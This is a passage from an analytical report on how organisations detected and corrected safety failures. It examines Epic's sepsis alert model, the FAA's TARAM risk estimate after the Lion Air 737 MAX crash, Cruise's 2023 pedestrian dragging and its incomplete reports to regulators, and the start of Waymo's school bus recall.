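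Wong and colleagues' 2026 study is a stronger effectiveness check because it compares both versions on the same 227,091 patient encounters. The four health systems showed clinicians the new version's alerts while the old one ran in the background. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When each version's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert from the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

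The new version also depends much less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to assess sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found little or no drop in AUC when they counted only predictions made before the first culture or antibiotics, though the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate test.

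False alerts are still a problem. Even after local training, Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or double its alerts.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of measuring accuracy overstates the model's performance. The study tested the version without local training at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when the researchers checked each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The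 hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it depends on the chosen time window and might improve with local training.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend some form of muting, and calculate that an eight-hour pause would greatly reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert can mute a later correct one, just as the patient is developing sepsis. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore count how many sepsis cases begin during the muted hours.

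None of these studies tested whether the new version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that links either version to better outcomes. In that study, the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the original model. But staff may also have started to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate without preventing any deaths.

Many hospitals also have not received the repair. Michigan learned of the extra alerts from its nurses. Other hospitals could learn of the model's low accuracy from a medical journal in June 2021, about three years after Epic released the model. Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 were still using the original.

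## The Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash: a calculated trigger for corrective action

The flight-control software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 was conventional code, not AI. The case is included because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a numerical rule for when a known hazard requires action, which the hospitals using Epic's alert lacked. The record of how the FAA used the rule is public. Of the four kinds of trigger, this is the one based on an estimated risk. Five weeks after the first crash, the FAA calculated that the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, and a second 737 MAX crashed three months later.

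The MAX's new engines tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. According to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing's solution included a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, and it relied on a single sensor to measure the angle. On 29 October 2018, that sensor failed on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The pilots tried to counter MCAS as it activated more than 20 times, but they lost control and all 189 people on board died.

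### How TARAM works

FAA engineers use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) when a fault turns up in airliners already in service. For faults that occur at a steady rate, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives this formula:

expected deaths = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F, frequency | How often the fault occurs per flight hour |
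| U, utilisation | Hours that each aircraft flies per day |
| Σ, number of aircraft | Usually the worldwide fleet, including aircraft not yet built |
| T, time | Days over which the engineer counts the risk |
| CP, conditional probability | The chance that the fault leads to a crash or other unsafe outcome |
| FIR, fatal injury ratio | Deaths, including those on the ground, per person on board |
| EO, exposed occupants | Average capacity of the aircraft, including crew |

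The first four inputs give the number of times the fault will occur. CP converts that number into a number of crashes, and the last two inputs convert crashes into deaths.

Engineers apply the formula to two periods. The uncorrected risk covers the time until the last affected aircraft retires, and helps the FAA decide whether to order a correction. The control-program risk covers only the time until airlines have installed the fix, including the time needed to design it, issue the order and distribute any parts. Passengers and crew bear this risk, and it helps the FAA decide whether the wait is too long.

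| Measure | Guideline | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected risk to the fleet | 3 deaths | Above this, the fault is probably a safety issue that needs correction |
| Uncorrected risk to one person | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | The same |
| Risk to the fleet during the fix | 3 deaths, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline crash | The fix should take no longer than this allows |
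| Risk to one person during the fix | 1 in 1 million per flight hour | Above this, the FAA should consider urgent action |
| Risk to one person during the fix | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | Above this, the aircraft should not carry passengers for any period |

A MAX crash would kill about 190 people, so a limit of 3 expected deaths permits about a 1 in 60 chance of one crash.

These values come from a draft edition that the FAA released for comment in March 2025, the date given in MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). In 2018 the FAA was using the 2011 edition. Under the draft, the guidelines do not "limit or compel safety action", and a Corrective Action Review Board decides what to do, based mainly on risk. A result above the limit therefore normally leads to a mandatory fix, but it does not automatically ground an aircraft.

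### The calculation of December 2018

FAA engineers prepared the analysis on 3 December 2018, and the board reviewed it on 11 December. The 2020 report of the House Transportation Committee gives the main assumptions. The fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and have a life of 30 years. When MCAS activated wrongly, 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. A crash would kill everyone on board, plus 5 people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

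The FAA predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths if Boeing did not change the software, even with the warning the agency had already sent pilots. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives a figure of 15.4 crashes and a fleet life of about 45 years. That fleet life could be consistent with a 30-year life for each aircraft if Boeing keeps building them for 15 years.

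The formula only multiplies its inputs, so the predicted number of crashes rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail. But no plausible estimate of that share would have made a fix unnecessary. Predicted deaths would fall from 2,900 to 3 only if no more than about 1 crew in 97,000 failed. The FAA had decided before the analysis was complete that Boeing must redesign MCAS.

The harder question was whether the aircraft could fly in the meantime. The FAA expected the new software by July 2019, seven months after the board met. By March 2019 the fleet had 387 aircraft, a reasonable average for the period because Boeing was delivering about 30 a month. The published figures then give a rough estimate of the number of crashes before the fix:

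15.4 × (387 × 7/12) / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.024

That is about a 1 in 40 chance of another crash, or 4.5 expected deaths. This exceeds the draft handbook's general limit of 3 and its limit of 1 for preventing a second crash. The lower limit would have allowed Boeing less than two months. The 2011 edition may have set different limits, so this does not prove that the board broke its own rule.

The risk to each passenger looked much better. Assuming each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the same figures give a risk of about 1 in 27 million per flight hour, well within the guideline. A board could therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on which measure it weighted more.

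The House Transportation Committee describes the result as one fatal crash every two years. That is an average for a fleet that would eventually be 12 times as large, and it overstates the FAA's estimate for early 2019. But the true risk at that time depended heavily on how many crews would fail:

| Crews who fail to respond | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before July 2019 | Expected deaths before July 2019 |
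|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.2% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 2.4% | 4.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 21% | 45 |
| 1 in 4 | 385 | 45% | 114 |

At 1 in 1,000, the wait was within even the stricter limit. At 1 in 10, it would be hard to defend.

### Where 1 in 100 came from

Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, worked on a different TARAM analysis in which he had to estimate how often pilots would mishandle a failure. He asked several FAA pilots, got wildly different answers, and settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable average. He is quoted in The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* as saying that the process "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

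At a hearing in December 2019, Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Transportation Committee, said the FAA had assumed for the MAX that 99 crews in 100 could react correctly within 10 seconds amid a "cacophony" of alarms, as Polek reported in *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation and called the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing noted the session in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. A 2016 dissertation that the committee cites found that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a sudden shock.

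The December figures could be checked against the Lion Air crash itself. The draft handbook calls for this kind of check, in which engineers use the same inputs to predict past events. Boeing had delivered about 240 MAXs by the time of the crash. Even if all of them had been flying since the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, the December figures would predict only about 0.04 crashes. For the formula to predict one crash, roughly 1 crew in 4 would have to fail.

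One crash is weak evidence for a rate, and sensors may have failed more often than the FAA assumed. The 1 in 100 figure also applied to crews who had received the FAA's warning, which the Lion Air crew had not. But if 1 in 4 was roughly right before the warning, the FAA was assuming that a written message would make crews about 25 times less likely to fail.

### What pilots and airlines were told

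| Date in November 2018 | Message | What it told them | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | Boeing bulletin | A faulty sensor can make the stabiliser push the nose down repeatedly, for up to 10 seconds at a time; use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser | MCAS; the likelihood of many alarms at once |
| 7th | FAA emergency directive | The same hazard and procedure, with a similar list of symptoms | MCAS; the Lion Air crash; any training |
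| 10th | Boeing message to airlines | What MCAS is, when it activates, and how far and fast it moves the stabiliser | The Lion Air crash |

Most MAX pilots first learned that MCAS existed from the third message, which Boeing sent after many airlines had asked for information. In 2016, Boeing had got the FAA's approval to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

A draft of the FAA's directive mentioned MCAS, but the agency removed the reference before sending it. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency, when they needed to recognise a runaway stabiliser and not troubleshoot MCAS. A crew with seconds to act does need a procedure more than an explanation, but pilots have to recognise the problem before they can choose the procedure. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House Transportation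 Committee that the symptoms of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. The long list in the directive did not help pilots tell the two apart, and the FAA required no training.

Boeing's bulletin also obscured a known defect. It listed an alert that warns when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors disagree, which it said appears "if the AOA indicator option is installed". The alert was supposed to be standard on every MAX, but a software error disabled it on more than 80% of them. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and had planned to fix it in 2020.

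On 27 November, Boeing officials met the union that represents American Airlines' pilots. One official predicted that the new software would take "maybe six weeks-ish". Boeing's officials also said that a single fault could not make MCAS fail, because the trained pilot was part of the system. A union representative objected that the Lion Air pilots had not even known MCAS was on the aircraft.

Both the bulletin and the directive depended on pilots remembering what to do, so they would be among the weaker actions under hospital guidelines. They were quick and cheap as containment, but nobody appears to have tested whether they worked. Even a small test could have detected a high failure rate. If 1 crew in 4 would fail even after reading the directive, a simulator test of ten crews would have had a 94% chance of including at least one that failed. Confirming the FAA's figure would have been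 much harder, because showing with 95% confidence that no more than 1 crew in 100 would fail requires testing about 300 crews without a single failure.

### From the decision to the second crash

The FAA let the MAX keep flying and let the fleet grow. Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the two crashes, all with the uncorrected software.

On 17 December, days after the board met, Boeing told the FAA that it had analysed single and multiple failures before it redesigned MCAS in 2016, but had not repeated the analysis afterwards. The redesign had given MCAS much greater power to move the stabiliser. Boeing nevertheless concluded that it had broken no rule. The FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019, and the draft report also found no violation.

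It is unclear how far up the FAA the December result went. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told House investigators that he knew the TARAM process but not the details of this analysis. In February 2019 he and other FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to two senior members of Congress as a "one-off". The House Transportation Committee asked who else had known of the prediction, and the FAA refused to answer. The agency had a trigger for corrective action, but apparently nothing required staff to escalate a prediction of 15 crashes to its most senior safety official.

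Meanwhile Boeing proposed that pilots' training on MCAS consist only of reading. It had a financial reason to propose this, since its contract with Southwest Airlines would have cost it nearly $400 million if the FAA had required simulator training. On 1 March the FAA official responsible for MAX training agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned that reading might not be enough.

Nine days later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had again activated MCAS. Under the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash in the four months since its directive was about 1 in 90.

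The FAA ran TARAM again on 12 March, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*. It grounded the MAX the next day, after many other countries had done so. It lifted the grounding in November 2020, and American airlines resumed passenger flights in late December. The new software compares readings from both sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots now train for an MCAS failure in a simulator. The work took 16 months longer than the FAA had expected in December 2018, partly because its scope grew. The expected length of the wait was therefore another doubtful input to the calculation, and it came largely from Boeing, which was making the repair.

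### Method, assumptions or decision

TARAM correctly showed that the fault needed a mandatory fix, by a margin so wide that errors in the inputs could not have changed the result. But it had a serious weakness as a basis for deciding whether to keep flying, because it produced a single number with no measure of uncertainty. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered after the crashes, found that the FAA's guidance did not explain how decision-makers should account for uncertainty. It also found gaps in how TARAM models the chain of events from a fault to a crash.

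The assumption about pilots was probably far too optimistic, and the House Transportation Committee puts much of the blame on it. But the FAA could have made a better decision without correcting it. Even at the assumed rate of 1 in 100, the FAA's estimated risk of waiting until July was 4.5 deaths, which gave it reason to consider halting deliveries, requiring simulator training and grounding the fleet.

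An FAA representative defended the decision in the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*, saying that the agency had recognised an unsafe condition from the start and that such analyses often overstate the danger. Dickson, who became administrator after both crashes, told a congressional hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made its decision. That is a poor argument for waiting, because containment does not require a complete account of the causes. Investigators took a year to finish their report, but Dickson's later written answers confirm that the FAA knew within days that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. At the hearing, Marco Eagle reports, Dickson also called the level of risk in the analysis "unacceptable".

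The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2023 that the FAA's response to the crashes followed its process for assessing risk, according to HSToday. This means that the staff did not ignore the procedure and that the procedure permitted the outcome. Press accounts of the report disagree about the days after the second crash. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* describes managers rejecting engineers' concerns, whereas AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* attributes the delay in grounding to a wait for more detailed data. In both accounts, the FAA wanted firmer evidence before it stopped flights, although it had accepted a rough estimate as grounds for continuing them.

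The decision therefore seems the most serious of the three failures. The board already had a result that indicated urgency, and the most important input was a guess that a small test could have challenged.

### What the FAA changed

Flying reported that the National Academies made 13 recommendations, with deadlines of 6 to 18 months. The National Academies noted that the FAA had told the reviewers it would welcome suggestions. According to AVweb, the inspector general found a year later that the guidance on assessing risk after accidents had not changed in more than a decade and that the FAA lacked quantifiable data on human factors. The FAA accepted all seven of the inspector general's recommendations.

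The 2025 draft handbook addresses part of the problem. It recommends that engineers repeat the calculation with a high and a low value when they have to rely on judgement for an input, particularly if the input concerns human reliability. For the MAX, this would have produced something like the table of crew failure rates above.

But the draft also tells engineers not to choose deliberately cautious estimates, because inflated risks could divert resources from more dangerous faults. That is reasonable when the FAA is ranking hundreds of faults, but less so when it is deciding whether a particular aircraft should fly next week. The board is supposed to consider how confident it is in the results, but the draft gives it no rule for cases where the low estimate permits waiting and the high one does not.

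## Cruise's 2023 pedestrian collision: technical and organisational causes

In October 2023, a driverless car run by the robotaxi company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. Cruise then had to decide, as the FAA had, whether to keep a fleet in service. It kept its cars on the road and told several regulators about the collision but not the dragging. Three weeks after the collision, California suspended its permit.

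Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed how the car behaved, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators. Cruise released both reports in a single filing in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

### The collision, second by second

At 9:29 pm on 2 October, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the intersection. A pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The table takes its times from Exponent and its speeds from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an analysis by an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University. Time zero is the moment the robotaxi hit her.

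| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk in front of the robotaxi | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane and walks into the Nissan's | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 |
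| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her, and its software registers a side impact | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath | Up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins to stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest with a rear wheel on her legs | 0 |

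She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent's calculation of stopping distance suggests that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her, although Exponent's summary says it might not have been able to. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and a brake command 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi's impact would have prevented contact. Software that responded to the first collision would therefore have had about two seconds to start braking.

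Exponent is more convincing about human drivers. It allows 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to stop, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds available. But a driver who began to react when the pedestrian got stuck in the next lane, 4.7 seconds before impact, would probably have stopped in time. As Koopman points out, California's vehicle code requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while she crossed its lane, because its software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived.

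### Why the car moved again

The robotaxi's tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent after the Nissan hit her, and it failed to classify her as a person. Exponent found that this failure did not affect what the car did after the collision, because the software treated any object that was not a vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable person. The failure therefore does not explain why the car dragged her.

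Just before impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact, rather than make an emergency stop and stay there as it would have after a frontal impact. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove off to find a better place to stop.

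Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause of the second movement, when the car dragged the pedestrian, and the map error a contributing factor. The distinction is somewhat arbitrary, since correcting either error would probably have kept the car still. A rule to wait for a remote operator after any collision that might involve a person would probably have done the same, but Cruise had no such rule. Its absence was arguably the most important of the three causes, because the rule would have protected the pedestrian even when the software was wrong about where she was.

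The published report is heavily redacted and does not include Cruise's reasons for the pullover rule. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that the company may have been responding to criticism of stalled robotaxis that blocked traffic. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about blocked roads and disrupted emergency scenes. If Koopman is right, the rule was itself a corrective action that introduced a new hazard.

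### The layers of control

CAST is a method for finding failures of control at every level. In a CAST analysis of this collision, the hazard is a car moving with a person under it. The constraint is that after a collision the car must stay still until a person or a reliable system has located everyone nearby. Neither Exponent nor Quinn Emanuel carried out a CAST analysis, but their findings and Koopman's provide most of the material for one.

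| Layer | What it did | Why it seemed right, or what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and tracking | Lost the pedestrian, then briefly detected her legs under the car without tracking them | The software did not consider that two other road users might collide; the sensors saw poorly close to the car |
| Collision classification | Registered a side impact | It relied on an inaccurate track of her position |
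| Pullover rule | Moved the car 0.05 seconds after it stopped | Cruise treated leaving the flow of traffic as the safer state |
| Remote assistance (contractors in Arizona) | Connected within 5 seconds, when the car was already moving | The car asked for help but did not have to wait for it |
| Safety engineering | Released a car that could drag someone it had run over | Staff later called the scenario "unrealistic"; no public record shows whether they had assessed it beforehand |
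| Company leaders | Kept the fleet running and concentrated on the news coverage | They saw the accident as the Nissan's fault, and warnings from the scene reached them late |
| State regulators | Let Cruise expand its paid service in August 2023, then restricted its fleet after a collision with a fire engine | They depended on the company's own accounts of accidents |

Investigators looking for a single root cause could have stopped at the second row of the table. The result would have been a software update that did not address the causes in the lower half.

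One organisational failure was not passing on information that Cruise's contractors already had. One remote operator saw the pedestrian land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw the car pulling over. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and understood at least partly that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise first labelled the accident minor and took two hours to raise it to the highest level. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any employee knew of the dragging that night.

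The complete video was ready at 2:14 am, but the system notified staff only when it had uploaded all of the car's other data, at 6:28 am. Meanwhile, an engineering director worked out what had happened from technical data and posted it in the company's crisis chat at 3:45 am. Cruise did not interview the remote operators until 10 October. It had a written plan for such emergencies, but staff abandoned it because, one said, it was "too manually intensive". A bystander called an ambulance, and according to Koopman there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

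Quinn Emanuel attributes the company's conduct to poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of its duties to them. These descriptions are fair, but they do not explain why so many experienced people behaved the same way. One explanation is that such conduct is normal in the technology industry. Luu, who published a condensed version of the report, writes that it is, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies. If Luu is right, replacing the managers would not be enough. Quinn Emanuel also recommends training, and having a senior engineer and a lawyer approve each accident report. The hospital guidelines rank both as weaker actions.

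### Three weeks without containment

On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick repair. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles.

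Cruise had not yet estimated how often such a collision could happen again, so its engineers spent the next three weeks searching past driving data for comparable situations and simulating how the software would respond. On 26 October they concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). Cruise paused all driverless operations that day, two days after California suspended its permit.

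At those rates, the chance of at least one such event in the first five million miles was between 5% and 39%. The accident therefore fits the higher rate better, though a single event is weak evidence. Whether the risk counts as rare also depends on the size of the fleet, and Cruise was planning to launch in more cities. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 35 million miles a year, and such an event would happen between once every three years and three or four times a year.

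Waiting to pause the fleet carried a smaller risk. If it was driving a million miles a month, the chance of a repeat between the accident and the pause was roughly 1% to 8%. Cruise could have avoided most of that risk without taking cars off the road, by switching off the post-collision pullover or putting safety drivers back in them.

### The recall of 950 vehicles

On 2 November, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. Cruise or GM owned all of them, so there were no outside owners to notify. In the version of Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) on the federal regulator's form, the field for the cause of the defect contains only "NR", for "not reported", but the description of the defect explains that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision.

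Cruise says the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The update needs to pass that test, but the test covers only one case, and another victim may fall at a different angle or end up under a different part of the car. The report mentions extensive simulations to estimate how often the fault could recur, but it gives no results from running the updated software through the same scenarios. It also gives no estimate of how often the updated car would stay stopped unnecessarily and block a road, which the pullover may have been meant to prevent.

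Driving could not have shown whether the repair worked either. To show with 95% confidence that the event now happened less than once in 10 million miles, the highest rate in Cruise's estimate, the repaired cars would have had to drive about 30 million miles without a recurrence, about six times as far as the company had driven in total.

The recall also covered only part of what worried the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. On 16 October, NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians in the road. NHTSA later noted that Cruise described the recall as being about what a car did after a collision. The recall report mentions no change to the software that had made a car accelerate towards a woman in a crosswalk.

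### What Cruise showed and what it said

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew of the dragging. The company spent that day briefing officials. It planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself", and answer questions.

| Audience | What Cruise showed | What it said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| News media | A short video that stopped at the robotaxi's first impact | Nothing; it told reporters the car had come to a complete stop immediately after impact |
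| Mayor's office | The full 45-second video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA | The full video, interrupted before the car moved again; Cruise sent the file within three hours | Nothing at the meeting or in its first two written reports |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably the full video, with connection problems; the DMV says what it saw ended at the first stop | Nothing |
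| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times | Confirmed it when they asked |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Nothing that day; Cruise says it offered the video, and the commission's analyst denies it | Nothing that day; on 19 October it sent the video and described the pullover but not the dragging |

Only the city officials, who had no power over Cruise's permits, got a clear answer. Two of the Cruise employees who met with them had never seen the full video. One described the moment the car moved again as a "jolt of lightning".

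Cruise's written reports to NHTSA are harder to excuse than its meetings, because internet problems affected only the meetings. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the reports largely to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when drafting the first one. In the second report, a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It included the dragging in the third, in early November, after GM pressed it to do so.

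The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October on the grounds that the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. To regain the permit, Cruise had to supply a root cause analysis, show how it had tested its changes, and explain why it had not shared complete data at the start. Koopman thinks the DMV was arguably reacting more to being misled than to the accident itself.

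### The finding on intent

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that Cruise's employees meant to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the same day and played it repeatedly for city officials, who might well talk to the DMV. Cruise would have been unlikely to do either if it had been trying to hide the dragging.

But Cruise employees may have made the video available while hoping that nobody would ask about the dragging. After the DMV meeting, one reportedly said "we dodged a bullet". In notes from the meeting to prepare for NHTSA, the deputy general counsel called the car's second movement, which dragged the pedestrian, the "Biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked about it. After the NHTSA meeting, another Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again.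 Nobody called NHTSA to explain. The deputy general counsel then approved the first written report, which omitted the dragging, as Koopman notes.

Quinn Emanuel acknowledges most of this and treats it as bad judgement. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if it kept to the terms. The agreement concerns the company and doesn't settle what each employee intended, but it is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding. Under a separate consent order in September 2024, Cruise had agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports and to report more about its operations for at least two years.

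Vogt resigned and Cruise dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also laid off 24% of its staff. The pedestrian reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise resumed driving with human supervisors in May 2024, but that December GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing its cost and growing competition. The driverless passenger service never returned, so the repair was never tested in that service.

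### What a commissioned investigation can establish

Quinn Emanuel had more access than most outside investigators get. In three months, it collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise, which paid for the report, also waived legal privilege over it, so the public can read its employees' private messages. Those messages are the report's strongest evidence, and much of the report is damaging to Cruise.

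Quinn Emanuel could not compel anyone to give an interview. The two remote operators who had described the collision to Cruise did not give one, and neither did four contractors who were at the scene. The firm learned of the remote operators only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December. It did not interview any regulators, so on the disputed question of what the DMV saw, it weighed the memories of Cruise's staff against a written order. Cruise's own security analysts examined the computer that had played the video and could not tell which version the DMV was shown.

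The reports' narrow scope was a more serious limit. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not review the company's safety systems or culture, and Quinn Emanuel left assessment of the cars' safety to others. Neither report therefore covers the fifth row of the CAST table, where an investigator would ask whether anyone had assessed the danger of moving after a collision. Stanford CIS (2024) adds that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

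An independent safety board chooses its own scope. The US National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas, and it gets technical help from a company's engineers but writes its own conclusions. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which may make witnesses more willing to speak. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the board criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks, its supervision of its drivers and the state's weak oversight, as well as the inattentive safety driver. A company's lawyers would have had little reason to examine the state's oversight and no authority to correct it.

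The board cannot order a recall or force anyone to accept its recommendations. Its report on the Uber crash took 20 months, so a company has to do its own investigation to decide what to switch off and repair in the meantime.

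## Waymo and school buses: checking whether a fix works

Cruise ended its driverless service before anyone could see whether its repair worked. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept driving, so outsiders could check its repair. In November 2025 it updated all its driverless cars because some had passed school buses stopped for children. A year later, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, and began to assess whether the repair was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which is consistent with NHTSA's finding.

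When a school bus in Texas flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, drivers must stop and wait until the bus moves off. Most of the dates below come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, and *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

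| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | The school year begins in Austin; bus cameras record the first violations that week |
| Mid-September | Most of Waymo's driverless cars now run the release that contains the fault |
| 22 September | A Waymo car in Atlanta drives around a bus as children get off |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a software update on all affected cars |
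| 20 November | Austin's school district has counted 19 violations and demands a suspension during school travel hours |
| 1 December | A Waymo car passes another Austin bus |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes an Austin bus after a remote worker answers its question wrongly |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 25 March | A Waymo car passes another Austin bus; the NTSB adds the case to its investigation |
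| 6 November | NHTSA replaces its evaluation with a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

### Who noticed

Waymo and Austin's school district found the pattern separately. Waymo's field monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September and then drove on. In October, its engineers were analysing a rise in such events. NHTSA acted on a single media report about the Atlanta car, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. The Atlanta incident also led the school district to search its own footage. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing, an official said in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

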